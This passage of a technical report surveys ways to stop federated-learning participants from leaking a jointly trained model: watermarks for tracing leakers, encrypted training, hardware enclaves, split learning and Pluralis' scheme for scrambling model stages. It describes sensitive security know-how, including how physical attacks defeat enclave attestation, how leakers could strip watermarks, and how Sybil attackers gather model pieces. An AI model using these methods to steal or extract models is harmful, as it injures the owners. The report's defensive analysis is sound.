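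Yu and colleagues partly concede this when they discuss suspect models that the investigator can only query. They suggest adding a shared trigger-based mark to establish ownership first, then using DUW to find the leaker. The two marks worked together in their test, and the model gave the assigned answer to 99% of the shared triggers. But this divides the two tasks as FedTracker does, and the group still needs the model file to name anyone.

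### Keeping the marks apart in the parameters

TraMark, Xu and colleagues' method, can identify a leaker from the suspect model's ordinary answers. It addresses a second cause of collision, averaging. If the server marks ten copies differently and then averages the versions that come back, the ten marks blend together. FedTracker and DUW don't prevent this blending, but mark every copy again in each round. TraMark puts the marks in a small part of the model that the server leaves out of the averaging.

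During the first half of training, the warm-up, the server uses ordinary federated averaging and adds no marks. It then reserves for marks the 1% of parameters closest to zero, which usually matter least to the model's answers. It can't choose them at the start because the parameters are still random and their sizes mean little. When participants had different kinds of data, skipping the warm-up lowered accuracy by more than four percentage points. Waiting until 70% of the rounds had passed left too little time to embed the marks.

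The choice then stays fixed. Let $M_w$ be a list with a one for every reserved parameter and a zero for every other, and let $M_m$ be the reverse. In each round, participant $i$ starts from its own copy $\theta_i$ and sends back its update $\Delta_i$. With $n$ participants, the server builds participant $i$'s next copy as

$$\tilde{\theta}_i = \theta_i + M_m \odot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \Delta_j + M_w \odot \Delta_i ,$$

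where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Ordinary parameters change by the average of everyone's updates, and reserved parameters change only by participant $i$'s own update. The server then trains each copy on that participant's triggers, changing only the reserved parameters:

$$\tilde{\theta}_i \leftarrow \tilde{\theta}_i - \eta_w \,(g_i \odot M_w),$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the error on the triggers and $\eta_w$ the step size. Five such steps per round were enough in the experiments.

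Suppose two participants are training a model with four parameters. After the warm-up, both have the same copy, (0.80, −0.50, 0.02, 0.60). The third parameter is closest to zero, so the server reserves it.

| | First | Second | Third (reserved) | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies after warm-up | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Update from participant 1 | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.03 | −0.20 |
| Update from participant 2 | +0.30 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
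| Participant 1 after masked averaging | 1.00 | −0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Participant 2 after masked averaging | 1.00 | −0.55 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Participant 1 after trigger training | 1.00 | −0.55 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Participant 2 after trigger training | 1.00 | −0.55 | −0.05 | 0.50 |

The first parameter rises by 0.20, the average of 0.10 and 0.30, in both copies. The third rises by 0.03 in one copy and falls by 0.01 in the other, and trigger training then widens the difference. If the server now averaged the third parameter too, both copies would get 0.025 and the difference would disappear. A weakness of this method is that two participants who compare their copies can see exactly where the marks are.

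Xu and colleagues mostly used handwritten digits as triggers, with one digit per participant. When the main task was to classify photographs in CIFAR-10, participant 3's copy learned to put every handwritten 3 in class 3, "cat". To trace a suspect model, the server submits all ten digits, finds the one that the model most often puts in its assigned class, and names the corresponding participant.

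In the main experiments, ten participants trained small image models. The researchers tested both even and uneven splits of the data among participants, and ran each experiment three times.

| Images | Accuracy, even data: unmarked / marked (%) | Accuracy, uneven data: unmarked / marked (%) | Copies traced correctly: even / uneven data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.60 / 91.20 | 91.52 / 91.31 | 96.67 / 100 |
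| CIFAR-10 | 89.15 / 88.58 | 87.01 / 86.26 | 100 / 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.91 / 61.13 | 60.19 / 58.95 | 100 / 100 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 21.05 / 20.91 | 20.09 / 20.06 | 100 / 100 |

On average, TraMark traced 99.58% of copies correctly, or all but one in 240. Xu and colleagues give the average loss of accuracy as 0.54 percentage points, although the figures in their table average to 0.64. Either loss is small next to the gains that drug companies have reported from joint training. Participants also received almost equally good models. On CIFAR-10, the best and worst of the ten copies differed by 0.6 points.

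These results depend on reserving enough parameters and using enough triggers. Reserving 0.5% of the parameters instead of 1% reduced correct tracing from 99% to 84%, and using 50 triggers per participant instead of 100 reduced it to 54%. Marking took about 0.7 seconds per participant per round, which is negligible for ten hospitals but would add up for thousands of phones.

The test with ten participants and small images was modest, but Xu and colleagues also ran a larger one. A hundred participants started with a vision transformer, a more modern type of network, which others had already trained on a large image collection. They trained it further to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The resulting model was 78% accurate, and the server traced every copy correctly.

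TraMark needs at least as many possible answers as participants, so a hospital model that answers only "tumour" or "no tumour" can support only two participants. The server can add spare answers before training starts. On CIFAR-10, a marked model with 20 possible answers instead of 10 was only 0.34 points less accurate than an unmarked one. But anyone who inspects a tumour detector with 20 possible answers will notice the spare ones, and a leaker could delete them.

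Different marks can also make the participants' updates harder to combine. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found this problem in some networks, including ones with batch normalisation. Their server uses additional examples to keep the copies' internal features similar.

### Marking a language model through one word

Training a separate mark into every copy of a language model with billions of parameters takes a lot of compute. EmbTracker, a method by Zhao and colleagues, trains a single mark and ties it to a different word in each participant's copy.

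A language model starts by looking up each word, or piece of a word, in a table. Each entry is a list of numbers called an embedding vector, which the rest of the model uses instead of the letters. The table in the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has 32,000 entries of 4,096 numbers each. Changing one entry alters less than a millionth of the model's parameters and has almost no effect on text that doesn't contain that word or piece.

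The server needs a secret trigger word for each participant. The participant signs a message with its private cryptographic key, and the server hashes the signature into a number that looks random, then uses that number to pick a word from the table. This could pick a common word, and the mark would destroy its normal meaning, so a group would want to exclude common words. Two participants could also get the same word. With 32,000 words, the chance of this is about 0.1% for ten participants and about 14% for 100, so the server should check for duplicates.

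Marking then works as follows:

1. The server chooses a trigger word of its own and inserts it into some of its training sentences. It trains the model to give a fixed response whenever the word appears, such as a certain class or an invitation to click on a link. During this training only the word's embedding vector changes. The server saves the resulting vector, $W_w$, and restores the original one.
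2. Before sending a copy to participant $k$, the server replaces the vector of that participant's trigger word with $W_w$.
3. Participants train small add-on modules on their own data and send back only those. The embedding table stays frozen, so local training can't blur the mark.
4. The server averages the modules. It then trains them briefly on sentences with its own trigger word, temporarily using $W_w$ for that word, so that the model keeps responding to the vector.

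Suppose participant 3's word is "heron". In its copy, any sentence containing "heron" produces the fixed response, because the model looks up the word and retrieves $W_w$. The word has no special effect in the other copies. The server trains $W_w$ only once and marks each additional copy by overwriting a few thousand numbers.

The investigator traces a suspect model by putting each participant's word into test sentences and counting how often the fixed response appears. The investigator names a participant only if the response rate for that participant's word reaches a threshold and nobody else's does. Zhao and colleagues regard 90% as satisfactory. This rule is more cautious than TraMark's procedure, in which the investigator always names the participant with the best match.

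The experiments had ten participants and covered 11 datasets, from spam detection to answering questions about pictures, each with even and uneven data. The models were BERT, an older language model, and seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5-VL. In all 22 settings, a participant's own word produced the fixed response at least 95% of the time. Other participants' words did so less than 10% of the time on the two question-answering datasets for which Zhao and colleagues plot the comparison. A gap that wide leaves little doubt about whose copy it is. However, these figures measure how well a mark works and are not directly comparable with TraMark's share of correctly traced copies.

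The marked model's accuracy usually stayed within one or two percentage points of the unmarked model's. The largest loss was 3.4 points, on picture questions that require outside knowledge. In some settings the marked model did better, by as much as 3.3 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the server's extra training helped, but differences of this size in both directions may be partly noise.

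TraMark reached the 90% threshold in ten of the 14 settings where it could be used. EmbTracker was considerably faster, and its advantage grew with the number of participants. For language models, EmbTracker is more practical, at least when participants train only add-on modules. If they trained the whole model, they would also change the embedding vectors, and the server would have to keep renewing the marks.

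A participant that knows EmbTracker's hash function can work out its trigger word from its own signature and restore that word's original vector. A leaker may not even need to do this, because the mark is in the embedding table and not in the add-on modules. If the underlying model is public, the leaker can sell just the modules, and the buyer can attach them to an unmarked copy.

Cheng and colleagues address a similar problem in image generators with FedOT, a method that hides a string of bits in every picture a copy produces, so an investigator needs only the pictures. The first bits are the same for all participants and prove ownership, while the rest differ so that the server can name the participant whose bits match best. The mark is in the component that turns compressed images into pixels, and a leaker could replace that component with an unmarked public version.

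FedOT discourages the swap by changing how the generator compresses images. Before federated training starts, the server retrains the compressing component to encode each picture as if it were a photographic negative, and retrains the pixel component to turn the result back into a normal picture. The network that participants train then adapts to this code. A clean pixel component can't decode it properly, so swapping one in badly degrades the pictures. Cheng and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the code, but the components couldn't learn to undo something that changed every time. Shifting the code or reversing its signs distorted colours. The negative gave the best balance between picture quality and protection against swapping.

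## The case for training on a model that participants cannot read

Even a perfect tracing scheme identifies a leaker only after the model has leaked, and as the LLaMA leak showed, nobody can then recall the copies. Tracing also deters only participants who expect to be caught and have something to lose. A company close to bankruptcy may leak the model anyway, and so may an intruder who has taken over a participant's computers. The alternative is to train the model so that participants never hold parameters they can read.

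In their 2019 survey, Avent and colleagues described two ways for a server to hide each round's model from the participants who train it. In one, the server encrypts the parameters and participants compute on them while they are still encrypted. In the other, a participant's computer decrypts the parameters only inside an enclave, the sealed part of its processor. The survey treated both as open problems, because encrypted arithmetic was very slow and many devices had no suitable enclave.

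### Arithmetic on encrypted parameters

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply numbers while they stay encrypted. Whoever holds the key can later decrypt the correct result. Let $[w]$ stand for the encrypted value of $w$. A participant that receives $[w_1]$ and $[w_2]$, and has an example with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, can calculate a linear model's output $\hat{y}$ without the key:

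$$[\hat{y}] = x_1[w_1] + x_2[w_2] = [x_1w_1 + x_2w_2].$$

It can also take a training step. If the right answer is $y$ and the step size is $\eta$, the new value of the first parameter is

$$[w_1'] = [w_1] - \eta\,([\hat{y}] - y)\,x_1 .$$

Suppose the parameters are 0.5 and −0.2, the inputs are 2 and 1, and the right answer is 1. The output is 0.8, which is 0.2 too low. With a step size of 0.1, the first parameter rises to 0.54 and the second to −0.18. The participant does all this arithmetic but sees only blocks of random-looking digits, which it returns to the server for decryption.

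In this example, the participant only multiplies encrypted numbers by its own readable data. Networks with several layers are much harder. From the second layer on, the participant has to multiply encrypted weights by encrypted outputs, which takes far more computing. It also can't see which numbers are negative, so it can't apply the usual activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and has to use a polynomial such as $z^2 + z$ instead.

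Each encrypted multiplication also uses up part of a limited allowance, and once the allowance runs out, decryption gives the wrong answer. A procedure called bootstrapping restores the allowance, but it is slow. In *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, Mihara (2026) measured almost half a second to bootstrap one block of 32,768 encrypted numbers on a fast graphics processor (GPU). Training has to do this repeatedly because every update builds on the one before.

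### Who holds the key

Most encrypted federated learning uses the same technique for the opposite purpose, to hide participants' updates from the server. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of privacy attacks and defences, describes the usual arrangement. Participants encrypt their updates, and the server combines them without being able to read them or the resulting model. It sends back the encrypted global model, which the participants decrypt and continue training. Every participant can therefore read the model and could leak it.

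Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning*, built a system of this kind in which 12 participants train a model to recognise handwritten digits. A trusted outside authority gives all of them the same decryption key. The design assumes that participants are honest and that the server is merely curious, so it does not protect against a leak. *BlindFL* (2025) criticises single-key schemes in general for defending against the server but not against malicious participants.

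Protecting the data has received more attention than protecting the model, as *On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks* (2025) notes. Even that paper is about outsiders who eavesdrop on the connection, not the participants at either end.

To hide the model from participants, the group has to keep the decryption key from them. In the version that Avent and colleagues propose, only the server has it. But a server that can decrypt the combined model can also decrypt each participant's update and may learn something about that participant's data, so the protocol has to force the server to add up the updates before it decrypts anything.

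The group can also divide the key among the participants, so that none of them can decrypt the model alone. The server cannot read the model either, but a large enough group of participants still can if they cooperate. All the multi-party systems with published timings below divide the key this way. Their timings are still a reasonable guide to how long training would take with a server-held key, since participants would do much the same arithmetic.

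### How large a model can be

Fully encrypted training works, but only for very small networks. Mihara trained a digit classifier with about 6,800 weights, roughly one thirtieth the size of the smallest network in the experiments of McMahan and colleagues. Ten passes over 4,800 reduced images took 49 minutes on a GPU. The encrypted network reached 90.35% accuracy, compared with 90.41% for the same network trained without encryption. An ordinary laptop can train an unencrypted network of this size in a few seconds, so encrypted training was around a thousand times slower, even though it ran on a much faster chip.

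Language models are even harder to train under encryption. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FELID*, adapted a two-layer BERT-style model (the standard BERT has 12 layers). They kept the original weights fixed and trained only small add-on matrices under encryption. One batch of 16 examples took 650 seconds, about eight times faster than the best earlier system. At that rate, a single pass over 10,000 examples would take almost five days. The client holds the key in this system, because the purpose is to hide the client's data from the company that hosts the model.

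POSEIDON, an earlier system, comes closest to what a group worried about leaks would want. Participants train on a global model that stays encrypted throughout, and they must cooperate to decrypt anything. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) reports that POSEIDON took 88 minutes to train a small image network with ten participants, and an estimated 175 hours in a setting with 50.

These figures rule out encrypted training for most models worth stealing. A thousandfold slowdown would raise the computing bill for the OpenFold3 project from about $170,000 to about $170 million, and the same chips would need about 80 years to finish the training. The slowdown for such a large network would probably be even larger.

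Encryption also makes the model hard to supervise. Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*, point out that POSEIDON's participants cannot tell when to stop training, or whether one member's poor data are damaging the model. In their design, participants also train on an encrypted model, but at chosen rounds they jointly decrypt a separate copy to which the server has added random noise. Training continues from the clean encrypted version, so the noise does not carry over into later rounds. On a collection of handwritten characters, the test loss (a measure of error) ended at 1.09, compared with 2.37 when participants added noise to every update. If the server held the key, it could do these checks itself.

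Kanpak and colleagues use encryption only after training. Each participant starts from the same public model, trains it alone and unencrypted on its own data, then encrypts the changes to the model's final layer and uploads them once. The server merges the encrypted layers in a few seconds, and nobody decrypts the result. The method works with full-sized public models because the encrypted part is small, fewer than 77,000 numbers even with 100 classes.

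Keeping the merged model unreadable lowers its accuracy. On five classification tasks, ten participants reached 61–79% with an encrypted model, compared with 20–48% for a participant training alone, 71–93% for a merged model that everyone could read, and 89–99% for a model trained on all the data in one place. On four of the five tasks, merging separately trained models lost more accuracy than encrypting the result did. A group can therefore have an unreadable model today if it can accept a single merge and a shared final layer, but not if it needs to train a large network together over many rounds.

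### Training inside an enclave

An enclave avoids the slow arithmetic because the processor decrypts the parameters and calculates with ordinary numbers. *HasTEE* (Sarkar, Krook and colleagues, 2023) describes Intel's version, SGX, which sets aside memory for a program and its data. The rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read that memory. Anyone relying on the enclave has to trust Intel's hardware and the program in the enclave, but not the machine's administrator.

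A round of training would work as follows:

1. The participant's machine loads the agreed training program into an enclave. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key tied to that processor. This signed statement is called an attestation.
2. The server checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are right, it knows that a genuine processor is running exactly the agreed program.
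3. The server sends the encrypted parameters and releases the decryption key through a secure connection that ends inside the enclave.
4. The enclave decrypts the parameters and trains on the participant's data. To the rest of the machine, the enclave's memory is unreadable.
5. The enclave encrypts the update so that only the server can read it, and passes it out. If it has to save the model to disk, it first seals it, meaning that it encrypts the file with a key that only the same program on the same processor can recover.

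Both sides need to examine the program before it runs. An enclave does not stop a badly written program from copying the parameters into an ordinary log file, and participants will want to know that the program does not send their records to the server.

The amount of protected memory varies widely between devices. TrustZone, the version in most phones, typically gives programs 3–5 megabytes, according to *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (Ait Messaoud, Nitu and colleagues, 2022). A seven-billion-parameter language model takes up thousands of times as much. The paper's system, GradSec, works within this limit by protecting only some of a model's layers. In one mode it protects a different set in each round, which cut training time by up to 56% compared with an earlier system that had to shield four of a network's five layers.

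GradSec is designed to stop participants from working out one another's data. Protecting only some of the model's layers can be enough for that, but it does little to prevent leakage. If the protected layers change from round to round, a participant can save each layer when it is exposed and eventually collect them all. The layers would come from different versions of the model, but late in training these versions differ little, and some further training on the participant's own data would probably correct the mismatch.

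Institutions have better hardware. Early SGX processors offered about 128 megabytes of protected memory, but Intel's server processors have supported up to 512 gigabytes each since 2021. Newer designs, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect an entire virtual machine, so groups can run their usual training software with few changes. NVIDIA added a similar mode to its H100 GPU, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, more than enough for a seven-billion-parameter model.

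The overhead on GPUs depends mainly on how much data leaves the chip, since that data must be encrypted on the way out and decrypted on arrival. In 2024 the company Phala measured a slowdown of under 7% for typical questions to a language model on a single H100. Training across several GPUs can slow down much more because they constantly exchange updates. Researchers at the University of Southern California found in 2025 that, with four protected GPUs, each training step took eight times as long on average and over 40 times as long in the worst case. NVIDIA says that its later Blackwell chips, which encrypt the links between GPUs in hardware, run at nearly full speed. Even an eightfold slowdown is much smaller than the slowdown from homomorphic encryption. An eightfold slowdown would raise the computing bill for the OpenFold3 project to about $1.4 million, which five large drug companies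 could afford.

Commercial products of this kind exist. NVIDIA's federated learning software, FLARE, can run both the server and the participants inside protected virtual machines, and NVIDIA lists protection against model theft among its uses. BeeKeeperAI, a company that grew out of the University of California, San Francisco, uses enclaves to run outside developers' medical algorithms on hospital data without revealing them to the hospital. There is little public evidence of how well such systems withstand a participant determined to extract a valuable model.

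### When the suspect owns the machine

Chipmakers sell server enclaves mainly for cloud computing, where the customer does not want to trust the data centre's administrators. They promise less protection against someone who can open the case and attach equipment to the hardware. Sarkar and colleagues also exclude side channels from their guarantees. Side channels are indirect clues, such as how long a calculation takes, from which an attacker may work out secret data.

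In autumn 2025, three research teams showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat these protections with inexpensive equipment. Battering RAM, from a team led by KU Leuven, broke the secrecy of SGX memory and the attestation of AMD's protected virtual machines. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered the secret attestation key of a genuine SGX machine. With that key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer look like an enclave, and the server distributing the model will send it a copy. TEE.fail, from an overlapping team, extended such attacks to newer Intel and AMD servers. It also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, so that an unprotected program could appear to be protected.

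Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said that it did not plan to release a fix for TEE.fail. This may be acceptable for a cloud customer, since an attacker would first have to get into a guarded data centre. In federated learning, however, physical attacks are the most important threat, because the participant is the suspected thief and keeps the server with the enclave in its own building.

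A group could require participants to rent protected machines from a neutral cloud company. A leaker would then need an accomplice inside the data centre. But participants would have to send their encrypted records to that data centre, and many groups choose federated learning to avoid sending their records elsewhere.

Enclaves on a participant's own premises still have some value. Without one, a single employee can copy the model to a memory stick in minutes, whereas tampering with an enclave's server takes skill and leaves more witnesses. The added difficulty is probably enough to stop a careless or opportunistic leak at a hospital or drug company, but not one that management has decided on.

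### Giving participants only some of the layers

A server can also withhold part of the model instead of hiding all of it, as in split learning. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning*, describe a version in which participant $k$ has the lower layers, $B_k$, and the server has the upper layers, $T$. For each example $x$, the participant sends its intermediate result, $z_k = B_k(x)$, together with the correct answer $y$, and the server measures the error:

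$$L_k = \ell\big(T(z_k),\, y\big).$$

The server then updates $T$ and returns $\partial L_k / \partial z_k$, which is all the participant needs to train its own layers. Periodically, it averages all the participants' lower layers, as federated averaging does with whole models.

The participant never receives $T$, so it cannot run the model alone. But it may be able to train a replacement for $T$, and how hard this is depends on where the server cuts the model. In McMahan and colleagues' digit network, a participant that holds everything up to the first hidden layer has 79% of the parameters and needs to train only the other 42,210 on its own examples. If the server cuts a deep network earlier, the participant has more to replace.

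The participant also gives up some privacy. In the version above, the server receives the correct answer for every example, and the intermediate results can reveal something about the input. Only the server holds the valuable upper layers, and it could leak them. Some researchers try to avoid this risk by dividing the whole model among many participants.

Offsite tuning is a related approach for a company that owns a large private model and wants to adapt it to someone else's data. Guangxuan Xiao, Ji Lin and Song Han at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed it in 2023. The owner sends the data holder a few layers from the two ends of the model and a compressed stand-in for the middle, made by leaving out some of the middle layers. The data holder trains the end layers with the stand-in between them and returns only the trained layers. The owner then plugs them into the full model.

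The stand-in has to resemble the real middle layers closely enough that the trained layers still work after the swap, but not so closely that the data holder already has a model worth stealing. Xiao, Lin and Han reported results comparable to ordinary fine-tuning on models with more than a billion parameters, while the version left with the data holder performed worse. The data holder also needed far less memory.

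Offsite tuning protects the owner's original model, but not what the data holders add to it. If several hospitals adapt a public language model together, any of them can insert the jointly trained layers into the public original and have the finished model. Offsite tuning would therefore suit a platform like Lilly's TuneLab, where one company brings a valuable private model, better than a group of equals that starts from a public one.

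### Using the model after training

Participants usually join a project to use the finished model. If the group gives each of them a readable copy at the end, protecting the model during training only delays the point when they can leak it. In the system of Yıldırım and colleagues, for instance, participants train throughout the project on parameters they cannot read, then jointly decrypt a noisy copy of the final model. The noise protects individuals' data but does not stop anyone from selling the copy, which has to be accurate enough to be useful.

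| System | Who can decrypt | What participants can read during training | What they can read afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correia and colleagues | Any participant | The global model in every round | The final model |
| Avent and colleagues, server-held key | The server | Their own data only | Nothing, unless the server releases it |
| Yıldırım and colleagues | All participants together | Noisy copies from chosen rounds | A noisy copy of the final model |
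| Kanpak and colleagues | A fixed number of participants together | Their own separately trained models | Those models and the shared model's answers |

Avent and colleagues explain why encryption does not easily solve this. A participant could run the encrypted model on its own computer, but the answers would be encrypted too, and the key that decrypts them would also decrypt the parameters. Someone else therefore has to take part in every prediction, either by holding the key or by running the model. The participant loses the convenience of a local model because it needs a network connection and has to wait for a reply.

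Kanpak and colleagues show the steps needed to classify a document when nobody may hold the complete key. A participant runs the document through the public part of the model and sends the encrypted result to the server. The server applies the encrypted final layer and finds the highest-scoring class without decrypting the scores. The other participants then help convert the encrypted answer into a form that only the participant who asked can read.

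A query took about seven minutes on one processor core with four possible answers and almost 29 minutes with 100. Kanpak and colleagues estimate that a GPU would reduce these times to about one minute and four minutes, respectively. Finding the highest score under encryption takes nearly all the time. Returning the scores themselves would take less than three seconds with four possible answers, but a participant could use them to reconstruct the hidden layer.

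At the slower speed, a hospital that classifies 1,000 reports a day would need only six processor cores, provided it could wait for the answers. A drug company that wanted to screen ten million molecules would need about 140 years on one core. In the tested version, all ten participants also have to help with every answer, so if one goes offline or leaves the project, nobody can use the model. The protocol can be set to require fewer participants, but then a smaller group could conspire to decrypt the model.

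This version is also not fully secure. Its security proof assumes more random noise in the decryption step than the software adds. Kanpak and colleagues calculate that a participant working with the server could repeat a query about 500,000 times, average out the noise and recover the secret key. They recommend blocking repeated queries and adding far more noise. They also prove that the server has to be honest, because when it asks participants to help decrypt a block, they cannot tell whether the block contains an answer or part of the model.

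Enclaves make delivery much faster, since the participant can run the finished model on its own machine at close to normal speed. But the model then stays on that machine for years instead of the weeks that training takes, which gives the participant much longer to attempt a physical attack. With split learning, the server can keep its layers and complete each prediction, so the participant depends on the server for as long as it uses the model.

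For many groups, the simplest arrangement is for one trusted party to run the finished model and answer queries, either for a fee or for free. This needs no special cryptography, but the trusted party sees every query, and drug companies may not want a competitor's contractor to know which molecules they are considering. The arrangement also protects only the parameters, because participants can still try to train a copy on the answers.

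## The case for splitting the model so that nobody can assemble it

Split learning needs a server that everyone trusts to hold the layers hidden from participants. Strangers who pool their computers over the internet have no such server, and anyone who offered to run one could leak the model. Pluralis Research, a company that develops ways of training models over the internet, proposes to divide the whole model among the participants and repeatedly alter the pieces. Even if someone collected every piece over several weeks, the pieces would not fit together.

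### Why strangers would train a model they cannot keep

In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), Alexander Long, who founded and runs Pluralis, argues that open models need a new source of money. He expects companies to stop giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and he doubts that volunteers could replace those companies. Folding@home, the largest volunteer network, briefly reached 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 billion billion calculations per second) in March 2020, when more than two million devices were simulating coronavirus proteins. Meta alone planned to own 350,000 H100 chips by the end of 2024, which Long estimates at about 350 exaFLOPS.

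Payment has brought together far more equipment. Long estimates that Bitcoin miners used 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, about 70 times what Meta's 350,000 chips would draw. This shows how much hardware people will buy to earn a return, but mining is much easier to distribute than training because miners barely need to communicate with one another. Their specialised chips also can't train a neural network.

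Long wants to pay contributors with shares in the model. Contributors would receive credentials in proportion to the computing they supplied, and anyone using the model would need credentials from them. According to Pluralis' *A Third Path*, someone with a credible idea and no capital could recruit contributors this way.

The shares are worth something only if nobody can take the model out of the network. Running a finished model on machines scattered across the internet is expensive, so anyone who had all the weights could run it in one data centre and charge less. Contributors who foresaw this would not join. Long therefore requires that extracting a usable copy take more computing than training the model from scratch.

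The reasoning holds for strangers who only want a financial return, but not for the five OpenFold3 companies, which paid to train the model because they wanted to use it themselves. Pluralis also has an interest in the conclusion, since it had raised $7.6 million from investors by March 2025 (Weiss, 2025, *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*).

### Collecting the pieces one at a time

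Pluralis divided a 32-layer language model into seven consecutive stages for a live training run (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). The first stage turned words into numbers and computed six layers, the next five computed four layers each, and the last computed the final six layers and the predictions.

Each machine held only the weights of its own stage. As in split learning, it passed on its results and later received the corrections it needed to update those weights. Eight machines held copies of the first stage, 16 held the last and usually about 15 held each of the others, so training could continue when some dropped out.

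An attacker can still collect every stage by rejoining under new names. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Suppose that the attacker controls a share $p$ of all machines, that the model has $S$ stages with $R$ copies of each, and that the network assigns machines at random at every time step. Long and colleagues calculate that after $T$ steps the attacker has held every stage with probability

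$$\left[1-(1-p)^{RT}\right]^S .$$

If a model is split into ten stages with ten copies of each, and an attacker controls one machine in a thousand, the chance that the attacker has held every stage is 1% after 100 steps, 60% after 300 and more than 99.9% after 1,000. A network that trains a model and then sells the model's answers runs for far more than 1,000 steps.

### Altering the pieces without altering the model

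Long and colleagues call their answer *unextractable protocol models*. They presented it in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and published an updated version in May 2026.

A stage typically ends by multiplying its results by a table of weights, the exit matrix $V$. The next stage begins by multiplying what it receives by its entry matrix $U$. The two stages can change these matrices together without affecting the model:

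1. Insert an identity matrix $I$ between the stages. Multiplying by $I$ changes nothing.
2. Split $I$ into a random matrix $T$ and its inverse, so that $I = TT^{-1}$.
3. Fold $T$ into the exit matrix, which becomes $VT$, and fold $T^{-1}$ into the entry matrix, which becomes $T^{-1}U$.
4. Discard $T$ and $T^{-1}$, and repeat with a new random matrix a short time later.

The model still produces the same outputs because $(VT)(T^{-1}U) = VU$. The earlier stage generates $T$ and sends it to the later stage, and both delete it after use.

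Suppose the matrices start as

$$V_0 = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad U_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad V_0U_0=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The stages apply two transforms, one after the other:

$$T_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad T_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

After both, the matrices are

$$V_2=V_0T_1T_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad U_2=T_2^{-1}T_1^{-1}U_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

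Their product is still the original one. But an attacker who saved the first stage at the start and the second stage after both transforms gets

$$V_0U_2=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-2\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

which is wrong in every position. To make the pieces fit, the attacker needs the product of the transforms it missed, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix. Here it is

$$T_1T_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

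The attacker was in the second stage when $T_2$ arrived, so it could have kept that matrix, but it never saw $T_1$. In a model that passes on 2,048 numbers per word, the bridge matrix has more than four million entries.

An attacker who reached the second stage one step earlier would have needed only $T_1$, which they would have received. The network therefore makes every newcomer wait two time steps before taking part. With a transform every 30 seconds, the wait is one minute, about as long as Long and colleagues expect identity checks to take anyway.

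The random matrices are usually orthogonal, meaning they rotate or reflect the results without stretching them. Repeated stretching would magnify rounding errors exponentially. Long and colleagues draw the matrices so that every rotation and reflection is equally likely, which leaves the attacker no pattern to exploit.

### Why skip connections help

In a simple network, a stage's entry matrix depends only on the transforms at its left-hand joint, and its exit matrix only on those at its right-hand joint. An attacker can therefore match each joint separately. For example, if an attacker held stages 1 and 2 together in January, and stages 2 and 3 together in March, it could combine stage 2's entry matrix from January with its exit matrix from March, and all three stages would fit together.

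Language models usually have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The input arrives scrambled by the left-hand transforms and has to leave scrambled by the right-hand ones, or the sum makes no sense. The stage therefore needs another matrix, $Q$, to convert one into the other. At each time step it becomes

$$Q \leftarrow T_{\text{left}}^{-1}\,Q\,T_{\text{right}} .$$

The attacker can no longer treat the two joints separately, because $Q$ depends on both. It has to hold every stage within three consecutive time steps, since the transforms it sees in that time let it convert all the pieces to the middle step.

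### How likely an attacker is to succeed

Each of a stage's $R$ copies is open to the attacker three times in such a window, and the attacker misses each chance with probability $1-p$. The probability $q$ of holding a given stage at least once, and the probability $P$ of holding all $S$ stages in at least one of the $T-2$ windows, are

$$q = 1-(1-p)^{3R}, \qquad P = 1-\left(1-q^S\right)^{T-2}.$$

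Long and colleagues publish the formula without worked examples. The figures below are this report's calculations from it. They assume a ten-stage model and a million time steps, which is nearly a year at one transform every 30 seconds.

| Copies of each stage | Attacker's share of machines | Places the attacker holds on average | Chance of holding a given stage in one window | Chance of getting the whole model |
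|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 3% | 5 in 10 billion |
| 10 | 0.67% | 0.67 | 18% | 4% |
| 10 | 1% | 1 | 26% | 76% |
| 100 | 1% | 10 | 95% | Near certainty |

The attacker in the first row would almost certainly succeed if the network applied no transforms, or applied them to a model without skip connections. In the last row, the attacker succeeds in a single window about 60% of the time, so 15 steps would normally be enough.

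The protection disappears quickly as the attacker grows. Long and colleagues consider the risk small as long as $3pR$ is below about 0.2, but at 0.2 (the second row) a ten-stage model still has a 4% chance of leaking within a year. Dividing the model into 20 stages would cut that to less than 2 in a billion, but more stages slow training because results have to cross the internet more often.

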